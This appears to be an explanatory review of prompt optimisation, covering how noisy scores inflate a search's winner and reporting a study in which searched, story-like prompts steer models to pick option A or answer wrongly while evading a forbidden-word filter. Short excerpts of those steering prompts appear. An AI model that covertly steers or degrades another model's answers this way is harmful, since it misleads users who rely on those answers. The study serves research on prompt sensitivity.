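| InstructZero (origin, 2023) | Output-only, plus an open helper model | Bayesian model of past scores | Any instruction the helper can write | 1 instruction × scoring questions |
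| ZOPO (origin, 2024) | Output-only, plus an open helper model | Gradient estimated from past scores | Any instruction in a sample from the helper | 1 instruction × scoring questions |
| ACING (origin, 2024) | Output-only, plus an open helper model | Critic trained on past scores | Any instruction the helper can write | 1 instruction × scoring questions |
| GEPA (2025) | Output-only, including any reasoning the interface returns | Written criticism of full runs, plus scores on each question | One prompt at a time in a system of several | 2 × batch size, plus the validation set if the revision passes |
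| PRESTO (2025) | Output-only, plus an open helper model and its activations | Surrogate trained on shared scores | Any instruction in a fixed sample from the helper | 1 instruction × scoring questions |
| p1 (2026) | Output-only, plus a generator whose weights the searcher can train | Scores used to update the generator | Whole instruction | 16 prompts × questions × answers per question |

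## How does a search pick a winner from noisy scores?

A search tests each candidate prompt on a limited number of questions and returns one with a high score. Part of that score is luck. Testing more candidates makes the search more likely to find a good prompt, but also makes it more likely that some prompt scores well by luck. With a fixed budget, the searcher has to choose between testing more candidates and testing each one more thoroughly.

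### The standard error of a score

For a candidate with true accuracy *A*, the score on *n* random questions has variance *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the true one:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

If a prompt's true accuracy is 60% and it is tested on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the observed score falls between about 55% and 65% two times in three. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

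When a task gives partial credit, the standard error over *n* questions is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions. The value of σ varies a lot between tasks. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a σ of about 0.48 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, so a batch of ten questions has a standard error of 15 points. On a task that gives credit for each formatting instruction the model follows, σ averaged 0.23, so the standard error for ten questions is about 7 points.

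### Selection inflation

Imagine a generator that writes 24 candidates, all of them truly 60% accurate. The searcher scores each one on its own 100 questions. The scores scatter around 60% with a standard error of 4.9 points, and the expected value of the highest is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx A + c_K \cdot \mathrm{SE}$$

where *c<sub>K</sub>* is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 24 candidates *c<sub>K</sub>* is 1.95, so the best one shows about 69.5%. On new questions it would average 60% again. The whole 9.5-point lead is selection inflation.

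The search by Batorski and colleagues used 96 candidates in total. With that many, *c<sub>K</sub>* is 2.49 and the best score is about 72%. Quadrupling the number of candidates from 24 to 96 therefore adds less than three points of inflation. Quadrupling the number of questions instead would halve the inflation for 24 candidates, to 4.8 points.

How much the winning score overestimates a prompt's quality depends on how many candidates the searcher scored, including those thrown away. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. If a search scores many equally good candidates and keeps the few with the highest scores, the largest overestimate among those few is also the largest among all the candidates.

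Real candidates do differ, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Suppose the true accuracies of the 24 have a standard deviation of τ = 3 points around 60%. The genuine share of the lead is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2} = \frac{9}{9+24} \approx 27\%$$

The winner now scores about 71.2%, and its true accuracy is about 63.1%. It is better than the average prompt, but about eight points of its apparent eleven-point lead are luck. The search has probably also missed the best candidate, whose true accuracy would be near 66%.

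### Why it helps to give every candidate the same questions

If all the candidates answer the same 100 questions, they share some of their luck. An unusually easy set raises every score and gives no candidate an advantage. Let ρ be the correlation between two candidates' results on the same question. Only the part of the variance that candidates don't share can decide which one wins, so the inflation becomes

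$$c_K \cdot \mathrm{SE} \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

In the example with 24 equal candidates, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation from 9.5 points to 6.7, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces it to 4.8. The shared luck still affects the winner's score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

Sharing questions also makes it easier to rank two prompts. For a candidate *c* and the current prompt *p*, both scored on the same *n* questions, Liu and colleagues give the variance of the difference as

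$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_c-\hat{A}_p) = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_p^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,p)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when questions that are hard under one prompt tend to be hard under the other. If it were negative, sharing questions would make the comparison noisier. Take two prompts near 60% accuracy whose true scores differ by five points. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time takes about 520 questions per prompt if each prompt gets separate questions. If they share questions and ρ is 0.5, it takes about 260, which is still far more than many searches use.

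When answers are either right or wrong, the difference between two prompts' scores depends only on the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted these questions for prompts before and after optimisation. On 49 test questions about the legal definition of hearsay, one optimised prompt fixed seven of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers and broke six, for a net gain of one. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the 13 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The net change would then have a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6 questions, so a gain of one is well within what chance would produce.

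The target model's own randomness caused few of these changes, at least where Mitra and Mahmud checked. They ran one unchanged prompt twice on 42 instruction-following questions, using GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, and one result changed. An optimised prompt changed ten results on the same questions and model.

### Many candidates or many questions?

With 1,000 calls, a searcher could test five candidate prompts on 200 questions each, or 50 on 20 each. The table below compares five such splits. It assumes that true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of three points, that every candidate gets its own questions, and that scores are roughly normally distributed.

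| Candidates | Questions each | Standard error | Score the winner shows | Winner's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2.2 points | 62.1% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 200 | 3.5 points | 65.3% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.9 points | 68.8% | 62.4% |
| 20 | 50 | 6.9 points | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 20 | 11.0 points | 85.5% | 61.8% |

Testing anywhere from five to twenty candidates works about equally well. The winner's score is a very poor guide to how many to test, because as candidates are added, it keeps rising after the winner's true accuracy has started to fall. A searcher who picked the number of candidates with the highest winning score would test fifty and get a slightly worse prompt than with ten.

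The best split between candidates and questions depends on how much the candidates differ. With a standard deviation of ten points instead of three, the best number of candidates would be between 20 and 50. It is therefore better to test a few candidates on many questions when the generator writes near-copies of one prompt, and more candidates on fewer questions when its output is more varied.

### Fresh questions each round

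One way to remove a candidate's luck is to test it again on different questions. In the example with 24 equal candidates, the searcher could proceed like this:

1. Score all 24 on 100 questions and keep the best five.
2. Discard those scores and test the five on 100 new questions each.
3. Choose the one with the highest new score.

The five finalists were lucky in the first round, but that doesn't help them in the second, where each has an expected score of 60%. The best of them scores about 65.7%, so the inflation is 5.7 points instead of 9.5. Averaging the old and new scores would use all the data, but half of the first round's luck would remain.

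Fresh questions have a drawback: a good prompt can have bad luck the second time and drop out. Acharya and colleagues work out a limit on this risk. Suppose a search keeps *W* prompts, writes *k* new ones from each, and rescores them all on *n* fresh questions. The probability that the best true accuracy among the kept prompts falls by more than ε is at most

$$W(1+k)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/c}$$

where *c* is at most 1 if every prompt gets its own questions and 2 if they share them. With *W* = 4, *k* = 3 and *c* = 1, keeping the probability of a 20-point fall below 5% takes 145 questions per prompt. For a one-point fall it takes about 58,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a search can often manage with fewer questions, but the batches that Acharya and colleagues drew in each round had only 10, 64 or 216.

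Acharya and colleagues chose the opposite policy for SPLICE, their optimiser, which rewrites some sections of a prompt and leaves others untouched. It scores each candidate once on a fixed validation set and keeps that score while the candidate survives. The best recorded score can never fall, but a lucky candidate can stay in the lead for the rest of the run. They therefore treat the winner's validation score as optimistic and report its test accuracy separately. They also calculate a limit on how far validation scores could differ from true accuracy on SST-5, a sentiment-classification benchmark. If the search had fixed all its candidates in advance, the limit would be 10.3 points. But earlier scores influence which candidates the generator writes next, and for that case they can only prove a limit of more than 24 points, which they acknowledge is too loose to be informative.

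Liu and colleagues compared the two policies with their optimiser, BudgetAPO. Using Gemma-4-31B as the target model and 250 calls per search, they either kept the same questions throughout or drew new ones at each step and retested the current prompt on them. Over seven benchmarks, the average score was 71.6% with fixed questions and 70.2% with new ones. Nearly all of that difference came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several passages, where the scores were 74.3% and 65.9%. The average over the other six differed by about 0.1 points. HotpotQA results also varied widely between repeated runs, so this is weak evidence for either policy. Retesting also uses calls, which matters more when there are only 250.

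### Successive halving and bandits

Testing every candidate equally wastes calls on prompts that are clearly poor. Successive halving spends less on them. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, use a version that divides the budget equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each. With 16 candidates and 1,000 calls there are four rounds of up to 250 calls:

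1. Test 16 candidates on 15 questions each and keep the best eight.
2. Test those eight on 31 questions each and keep four.
3. Test the four on 62 questions each and keep two.
4. Test the last two on 125 questions each and return the better one.

An equal split would have given every candidate 62 questions. Suppose that one of the 16 is truly 65% accurate and the others are all 60%. If each round uses new questions and ignores earlier scores, halving picks the better prompt about 27% of the time, compared with 21% for an equal split and 6% for a random choice. The improvement is modest because first-round scores, based on only 15 questions per candidate, are so noisy that the better prompt has about a one-in-three chance of finishing in the bottom half and being eliminated.

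Successive halving comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, problems named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull of an arm gives a random reward, just as each model call with a candidate prompt gives a random score. Shi and colleagues distinguish regret minimisation, where the goal is to collect as much reward as possible along the way, from best-arm identification, where the only goal is to name the best arm at the end.

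ProTeGi, the method of Pryzant and colleagues, used UCB, an algorithm designed to maximize the total reward collected during the search. At each step, UCB tests the candidate with the highest sum of its average score and a bonus for uncertainty, so most calls go to whichever candidate looks best. That makes sense for a business that earns money from every call, but someone searching for a prompt gains nothing from correct answers during the search. They need to test the leader and the runner-up about equally to find out whether the leader is really better. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that best-arm identification, which aims only to find the best candidate, is the better fit.

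Shi and colleagues also tested continuous rejection, which drops a candidate as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough instead of waiting for a round to end. On GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the two methods improved average performance by 3% to 16% over earlier selection methods. Neither works well when there are more candidates than calls, because each candidate needs at least one test. For large pools, they turned each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, so that a score for one prompt gave information about similar ones. These versions beat comparable methods by 16% to 45% when candidates outnumbered calls. The target models are old, but the argument for testing close rivals more thoroughly doesn't depend on the model.

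### Choosing informative questions

A searcher can also save calls by choosing the questions carefully. A question that the target model answers correctly under every prompt gives no help in choosing between them, and neither does one that it always gets wrong. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Select Smarter, Not More*, treat prompts like students taking an exam that adapts to their answers. Their method, POES, gives each prompt *p* an ability θ<sub>p</sub> and each question *i* a difficulty *b<sub>i</sub>*, and models the chance of a correct answer as

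$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-b_i)}}$$

When the two leading prompts have similar abilities, a question's usefulness for telling them apart is roughly proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of a correct answer at the midpoint of the two abilities. This product is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 and about 0.05 when *q* is 0.95, so the first question is about five times as useful.

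Choosing only by this value could fill the set with one type of question. POES therefore picks a set *S* that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S} u(i) + \lambda \sum_{j\in V}\max_{i\in S}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

Here *u*(*i*) is the value of question *i*, *V* is the full pool of questions, and sim measures how similarly two questions are worded. The second sum is large when every question in the pool has a close match in the chosen set. POES uses random questions for the first two or three rounds. After that, it refits the abilities and difficulties in each round and swaps at most five questions, so that scores from neighbouring rounds remain comparable.

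Ma and colleagues tested POES on 36 tasks, using 20 questions per round from a pool of about 200. They report average accuracy 6.2% higher than with the best competing way of choosing questions. Twenty questions chosen by POES did as well as 30 to 50 chosen naively. Their random comparison kept the same random set for the whole search, so the results don't show how POES compares with drawing new random questions each round.

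The model behind POES also rests on the doubtful assumption that each prompt has a single ability, so a better prompt must be more likely to succeed on every question. The hearsay prompt that fixed seven answers and broke six doesn't fit that pattern. In practice, a score on deliberately chosen questions can help rank prompts, but estimating accuracy on the whole task requires randomly drawn questions.

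### A separate validation set

After narrowing down the candidates on training questions, the searcher can choose between the finalists on validation questions that the search has not used. The inflation in the winner's score then depends on the number of finalists, not the number of earlier candidates. Five equally good finalists, each scored on 200 validation questions, would inflate the winner's score by about 4 points, or less if they share the questions. Scoring the winner once on the test set removes the remaining inflation.

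This protection weakens when information from the validation set reaches the generator. Mitra and Mahmud built an optimiser in which GPT-5 rewrites a prompt up to three times. From the second rewrite on, GPT-5's input includes the validation answers that the previous rewrite fixed or broke. They tested the optimiser on five benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini as target models. In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test, so about two thirds of the gain carried over to new questions. In the seven of those runs outside MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the average gains were 15.0 points on validation and 8.9 on test. The hearsay prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini went from 19 to 24 correct answers out of 25 on validation, and from 35 to 36 out of 49 on test.

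The average gap of 2.7 points doesn't measure selection inflation alone. Choosing the best of three rewrites on validation sets of 14 to 32 questions could produce a gap that size by itself. But GPT-5 could also have tailored its instructions to the validation questions it saw, and eight of the 17 runs returned the last rewrite without choosing by score.

Showing the generator the test questions can raise the score much more than selection does. In a separate check on the hearsay task, an earlier version of the optimiser scored 73.4% on 64 test questions that GPT-5 had not seen, and 95.3% when Mitra and Mahmud gave GPT-5 the same questions as feedback.

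### What a limit of 250 calls does to a search

A separate validation set also uses up calls, and a small budget may not cover it. Liu and colleagues designed BudgetAPO for this situation. It starts by running the initial prompt on 16 questions to estimate σ, then chooses the number of questions *n* that should give a standard error of ten points:

$$n = \left(\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{0.10}\right)^2, \quad \text{with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30}$$

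BudgetAPO scores every candidate prompt on the same *n* questions throughout the search. At each step, it gives the generator up to three failed answers, and the generator writes two new prompts. BudgetAPO accepts a new prompt only if it scores higher than the current one. With 250 calls, the search can run 11 steps at ten questions per candidate, but only four at 25.

The comparison covered six optimisers, five target models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks. Each combination ran three times with a limit of 250 calls to the target model, for 630 runs in all. Every search started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." One optimiser, aPSF, splits a prompt into components and rewrites one at a time.

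| Optimiser | Average test score | Runs that returned the starting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BudgetAPO | 63.5% | 13% |
| OPRO | 61.5% | 24% |
| aPSF | 61.2% | 0% |
| MIPROv2 | 61.0% | 0% |
| GEPA | 59.9% | 86% |
| GrIPS | 59.8% | 16% |
| No search | 59.0% | n/a |

GEPA scored poorly mostly because it had too few calls. On five of the seven benchmarks, its first validation pass needs 300 questions, so it ran out of calls before it could choose a better prompt. With 1,000 calls on Gemma-4-31B, it scored 71.9%, slightly above BudgetAPO's 71.6%. The table is therefore weak evidence of how good GEPA's prompts are when it has enough calls to test them.

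BudgetAPO came first on all five target models, by 1.0 to 2.7 points, but its results are sensitive to its settings. On Gemma-4-31B, aiming for a standard error of 5, 15 or 20 points instead of 10 lowered its average to between 69.2% and 70.3%, still above the best rival's 68.9%. If Liu and colleagues chose 10 points after seeing these results, that choice inflated the reported lead somewhat.

They also checked how well search scores predicted performance on new questions. For each of the 35 pairs of model and benchmark, they took 9 to 13 prompts from one BudgetAPO run and tested them on 40 held-out questions. The median rank correlation between search scores and held-out scores was only 0.20. The selected prompt beat its group's average by a median of 1.7 points, and was ahead in 24 of the 35 cases. Noise in the check accounts for part of the weak correlation, since a score on 40 questions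 has a standard error of nearly 8 points at 60% accuracy.

A search can still detect large improvements despite the noise. In one HotpotQA run, BudgetAPO tried 22 candidates on ten questions and accepted three of them. The score on those ten questions rose from 46.9% to 71.4%, and the test score rose from 50.6% to 68.9%. The final prompt told the model to copy the shortest possible answer from the text and write nothing else, which suited a benchmark that penalizes extra words.

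## Can prompts unrelated to a task steer a model?

Most prompts that searches find describe the task, like the one that told a model to copy the shortest possible answer from a HotpotQA passage. But models can also do well with prompts unrelated to the task. Researchers noticed this several years before anyone searched for such prompts.

### Irrelevant instructions before prompt search

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested whether models use instructions the way people do. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to put around the two sentences, and finished writing them before running the main tests so that they could not pick the ones that suited a conclusion. The templates fell into four broad groups:

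- **Instructive** templates asked the right question, for example "Are we justified in saying that...?"
- **Misleading** templates asked a different question, such as whether the text was sports news.
- **Irrelevant** templates inserted an unrelated sentence, such as a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long.
- **Null** templates added no words at all.

In most of the experiments, the models were given between 4 and 256 labelled examples before the test. They learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. This held for every model, from 235 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The models did far worse with null templates, which Webson and Pavlick take as evidence that they were not ignoring the template.

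The labelled examples make the result less surprising, because a few solved cases show what the task is regardless of the template. Tests without examples are closer to prompt search. Only the T0 models, which had been trained to follow instructions, scored well above chance in those tests. The two T0 versions with 11 billion parameters did significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones. Even so, one of them, T0++, scored 78% with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%. It scored 72% when the template was a remark about Middle English inflections.

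The required answer words affected accuracy more than the templates did. After 32 examples, one model's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower when it had to answer "no" if one sentence followed from another and "yes" if it didn't. A misleading template with the usual "yes" and "no" often beat a proper instruction that asked for "cat" and "dog".

Webson and Pavlick argued that models that perform this well with the wrong instructions probably don't understand instructions as people do. That argument assumes people would do badly with the same instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) and found that people also reliably ignore irrelevant instructions and do well on the underlying task. Good performance under an irrelevant prompt may therefore only mean that the input makes the task clear. A school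 mathematics problem, for example, makes the task very clear because it ends with a question. It would be more surprising if an unrelated prompt raised accuracy above what good instructions achieve, or controlled which answer the model gave.

### How the search for spurious prompts works

Batorski and colleagues reported both of these effects in May 2026. Unlike Webson and Pavlick, they searched for the irrelevant prompts that work best, so their results describe the best prompts they found, not irrelevant prompts in general.

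The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, receives long instructions for each benchmark. For GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the instructions name the benchmark and call for prompts of 45 to 180 words that have "nothing to do with mathematics". They suggest secretive, ritual or nocturnal themes and discourage including general advice to be correct, precise or careful. Each prompt must still tell the target model to answer the user's question and specify the format of the last line.

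A program then checks each prompt for forbidden words, using a separate list for each type of task. Prompts for medical tasks may not mention patients or treatment, and prompts for murder mysteries may not mention clues or deduction.

The search then goes through its three rounds of variations. Each round scores its candidates on a fresh part of the training set plus a replay buffer, which holds the sample of earlier questions. If *D<sub>i</sub>* is the fresh part for round *i* and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the buffer after that round, the scoring set *S<sub>i</sub>* is

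$$S_i = D_i \cup R_{i-1}, \qquad R_i = R_{i-1} \cup \mathrm{Sample}_{\alpha}(D_i)$$

where Sample<sub>α</sub> picks a random fraction α of the questions. With 100 fresh questions per round and α = 10%, the first three scoring sets would contain 100, 110 and 120 questions.

Candidates from different rounds are therefore tested on mostly different questions, so an easy batch can help a whole round of candidates reach the final. The validation set corrects for some of this, because all the finalists are tested on the same questions.

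### Accuracy on four models

The search ran on four target models: Qwen3.5-27B, OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3.5-0.8B. The number before the "B" is the parameter count in billions. Batorski and colleagues compared spurious prompts with seven general-purpose prompts, such as an instruction to reason step by step, and with PromptWizard, the task-aware optimiser. They also searched for a "universal" spurious prompt for each model, using questions from all seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over the benchmarks.

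| Target model | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious, one per benchmark | Spurious, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

Spurious prompts clearly led only on Qwen3.5-27B. They scored slightly below the best general-purpose prompt on the two smallest models, and slightly below PromptWizard on OLMo-3-7B. Choosing the best of seven general-purpose prompts after seeing the results slightly overstates how well those prompts perform. But each spurious prompt came from a search over 96 candidates, while the general-purpose prompts were used unchanged.

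The results for Qwen3.5-27B vary a lot between benchmarks. The paper doesn't list the test set sizes, but readers can infer them from the scores. For example, every GPQA score for the general-purpose prompts is a multiple of one ninetieth, which suggests a test set of 90 questions. That is about 20% of the 448 questions in GPQA's main set, which fits the paper's statement that 20% of the questions were kept for testing in benchmarks without a training split.

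| Benchmark | Test questions (inferred) | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 83.1% | 83.1% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 100 | 34.0% | 33.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 1,273 | 82.9% | 82.3% | 88.1% | 89.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 90 | 41.1% | 49.6% | 54.4% | 50.8% |
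| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 95.8% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| MuSR (mysteries and puzzles) | 50 | 70.0% | 71.3% | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exams in many subjects) | 800 | 48.8% | 60.2% | 67.1% | 61.9% |

Chance can't explain the lead on GSM8K. With 1,319 questions, the standard error of the difference between 92% and 83% is about 1.3 points, even if the two prompts' errors are uncorrelated. The leads on MedQA and MMLU-Pro are also too large to be noise. The lead on GPQA could be noise, because 4.9 points over PromptWizard amounts to four or five questions, and a single score near 50% has a standard error of 5.3 points. On MuSR, each question is worth two points, so the small differences there aren't meaningful.

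The spurious prompts therefore helped Qwen3.5-27B, but not necessarily because they were irrelevant. That model also generated the prompts, so the only clear gain came when a model wrote prompts for itself. When Batorski and colleagues tested smaller generators, the advantage mostly disappeared. With prompts from Qwen3.5-4B, the 27B model scored 79.3% on GSM8K, below the 83.1% it reached with a plain instruction to reason step by step. It scored 81.2% on MedQA, also below its score with the best general-purpose prompt, and its MATH500 score fell from 46.0% to 36.7%. With prompts from the mid-sized Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 82.0% on MedQA and 44.0% on MATH500.

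Batorski and colleagues take this to mean that larger generators explore the space of spurious prompts better. Larger generators may also be better at hinting at the task without using a forbidden word.

### Steering towards particular answers

The same search can maximise goals other than accuracy. In separate experiments, Batorski and colleagues looked for prompts that made a model answer wrongly, choose option (A), or give an even number, a prime number or a number below 10. They compared these spurious prompts with direct commands such as "Always pick the first answer". Each cell below gives the percentage of responses that met the goal, first under the direct command and then under the spurious prompts.

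| Goal and benchmark | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, GPQA | 51.1 / 68.2 | 63.3 / 63.9 | 71.1 / 69.7 | 92.2 / 99.7 |
| Option A, OpenBookQA | 83.0 / 82.8 | 35.2 / 81.5 | 24.4 / 73.7 | 89.9 / 99.9 |
| Option A, MMLU-Pro | 28.4 / 59.0 | 51.5 / 70.6 | 35.9 / 58.0 | 89.0 / 99.0 |
| Wrong answer, GPQA | 75.7 / 81.5 | 81.1 / 79.3 | 79.0 / 79.3 | 71.1 / 72.2 |
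| Wrong answer, OpenBookQA | 63.4 / 63.9 | 57.8 / 54.9 | 86.6 / 46.4 | 92.0 / 81.0 |
| Wrong answer, MMLU-Pro | 77.8 / 78.2 | 86.3 / 85.7 | 82.9 / 85.0 | 82.9 / 86.5 |
| Even number, GSM8K | 70.8 / 75.2 | 66.5 / 68.6 | 77.9 / 72.6 | 89.5 / 68.9 |
| Prime number, GSM8K | 13.4 / 14.4 | 13.8 / 15.0 | 16.9 / 14.8 | 65.7 / 15.4 |
| Below 10, GSM8K | 21.8 / 28.0 | 22.7 / 30.6 | 40.5 / 35.2 | 78.0 / 18.3 |

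#### Option A

Steering to option A worked best. On a four-option benchmark whose correct answers are spread evenly, a model that answered well would pick A about a quarter of the time, but Qwen3.5-27B picked it on nearly every question under the spurious prompts. The spurious prompts beat the direct command in 10 of the 12 comparisons, sometimes by more than 40 points.

The comparison favours the spurious prompts, though, because each direct command was a single sentence that nobody had optimised. A search over different wordings of "pick the first answer" might also have come close to 100%.

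#### Wrong answers

Interpreting the wrong-answer results requires knowing how often the model would have been wrong without steering. On GPQA, the spurious prompts produced wrong answers on 72% to 82% of questions, while random guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time. With 90 questions, the standard error for a 75% rate is 4.6 points, so none of the four results differs clearly from guessing.

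A model that knew the answer and deliberately avoided it would do better than that. Suppose it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its normal accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. If it avoids every answer it knows, the share of wrong answers becomes

$$k + \tfrac{3}{4}(1-k)$$

Qwen3.5-27B reached 54.4% on GPQA with the prompts meant to raise accuracy, which gives a *k* of about 0.39. If it deliberately avoided the answers it knew, it would be wrong about 85% of the time. It was wrong 72% of the time under the prompts meant to cause wrong answers, so those prompts seem to have stopped it from using what it knew without making it choose wrong answers deliberately.

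The OpenBookQA results are stronger evidence. Qwen3.5-27B normally gets only 4% to 8% of those questions wrong, but the spurious prompts raised its error rate to 81%. OLMo-3-7B normally gets 14% to 27% wrong, and the spurious prompts raised that to 46%. Llama-3.2-1B got 55% wrong, which is within its normal range. The direct command still worked better on the two larger models, raising the error rate to 92% for Qwen3.5-27B and 87% for OLMo-3-7B.

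#### Types of number

The number tests show little steering. Batorski and colleagues don't tabulate how often the models give even, prime or small answers without steering, and that baseline matters because GSM8K's correct answers include many of each. Under the spurious prompts, all four models gave prime answers between 14.4% and 15.4% of the time. Such similar rates from such different models suggest that the prompts had almost no effect and that about 15% of answers are prime anyway.

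When told directly to give a prime number, Qwen3.5-27B did so 65.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% under the spurious prompts. For numbers below 10, the figures were 78.0% and 18.3%. Batorski and colleagues acknowledge these mixed results and attribute them to the difficulty of conveying a complex rule without stating it. They also suggest that steering grows stronger with model size in the Qwen family. The option A results fit this pattern, but the spurious prompts produced fewer even and small numbers on the 27B model than on the 0.8B one.

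### Instructions in the form of stories

These prompts are unrelated to the task only if read very literally. The generator was given the true goal of each search. For option A, its instructions also ruled out writing "pick A" and suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path". One resulting prompt describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a cloud. It then instructs the model, in slightly odd English, to choose the first option: when the model sees a list of options, "the first one is the only presence felt".

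The prompt for wrong answers is about a weaver, for whom the option that fits the pattern is a trap, and the model should choose the one that "feels like a mistake in the weave". In the prompt for prime numbers, the model should produce a result that "cannot be arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is close to a definition of a prime. As the table shows, this second prompt had little effect, so restating a goal as a story doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

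Many of the accuracy prompts work the same way. On GPQA, the prompt for OLMo-3-7B casts the model as a lighthouse keeper with five lenses, four of them cloudy. It tells the model to treat the answer options as lenses, ignore those that blur the light, and report the clear one. The MuSR prompt for Qwen3.5-27B is about navigation and asks for the course that "points directly to the destination without deviation". These are ordinary instructions to eliminate bad options and pick the right one. The word filter missed them because it only checks for particular words.

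The MATH500 prompts are much closer to being unrelated to the task. The one for Qwen3.5-0.8B asks for a description of a sea of liquid mercury, and the one for OLMo-3-7B is about kneading dough before dawn. Neither describes solving a problem or choosing an answer, apart from a last line in the required format. Even so, spurious prompts beat the best general-purpose prompt on MATH500 for three of the four models, by 4.7 points on Qwen3.5-0.8B, 9.7 on OLMo-3-7B and 12.0 on Qwen3.5-27B. On Llama-3.2-1B they were 5.3 points behind. With only about 100 test questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

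#### Comparing the prompts with random text

Batorski and colleagues did check whether their prompts were related to the tasks. They turned each prompt and each task description into a vector by averaging a model's internal activations over the text. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors **u** and **v**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

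Spurious prompts were about as similar to the task descriptions as random unrelated prompts, such as a request for a field note about restoring a lighthouse lens. PromptWizard's prompts and the usual step-by-step instructions were much more similar to the task descriptions. This is good evidence that the spurious prompts and the tasks are about different subjects, but weak evidence that the prompts contain no instructions relevant to the tasks. A story about sorting tiles can share few words with a science exam and still include an instruction that applies to it, such as to find the one piece that fits.

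Batorski and colleagues don't report how the random prompts affect accuracy, which would have been a more useful test. If the lighthouse field note had also raised Qwen3.5-27B's GSM8K score to 92%, the search and its stories would have been unnecessary. A score still at 83% would have made a much better case that the wording found by the search matters.

Small, irrelevant changes to a prompt can affect scores. *Dating the Model* (2026) studies the effect of the current date, which some systems insert into the system prompt without telling the user. Across nine models and six datasets, changing the date shifted accuracy by up to 6% on multiple-choice questions and up to 14% on mathematical reasoning. But in a test with six rewordings of the system prompt, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.78% of the mean, the same as for different dates. An irrelevant prompt picked at random would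 therefore usually change little, but a search that tries 96 of them selects for the exceptions.

### Which parts of the prompts matter

In another experiment, Batorski and colleagues removed the stories and told the generator to write prompts in which 65% to 90% of the tokens were gibberish, such as invented syllables and strings of symbols. On GPQA, these raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy to 55.2%, compared with 54.4% for the readable spurious prompts. OLMo-3-7B scored 35.6% with gibberish and 33.3% without, and the two smaller models did slightly worse with gibberish. The test set was small, so all of these differences could be noise.

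Steering to option A weakened much more. Qwen3.5-27B chose A 99.7% of the time with the readable prompts and 56.7% with gibberish, and Llama-3.2-1B fell from 63.9% to 38.2%. One would expect this if the readable prompts steered the models by telling them what to do.

The gibberish prompts also contained meaningful instructions. Between the strings of symbols, the accuracy prompt that Batorski and colleagues print includes "No extra text", "Stop now" and "Do not write more". This prompt fits well with their conclusion that structural constraints alone can change a model's behaviour, since without the story it is just an instruction to answer briefly in a set format.

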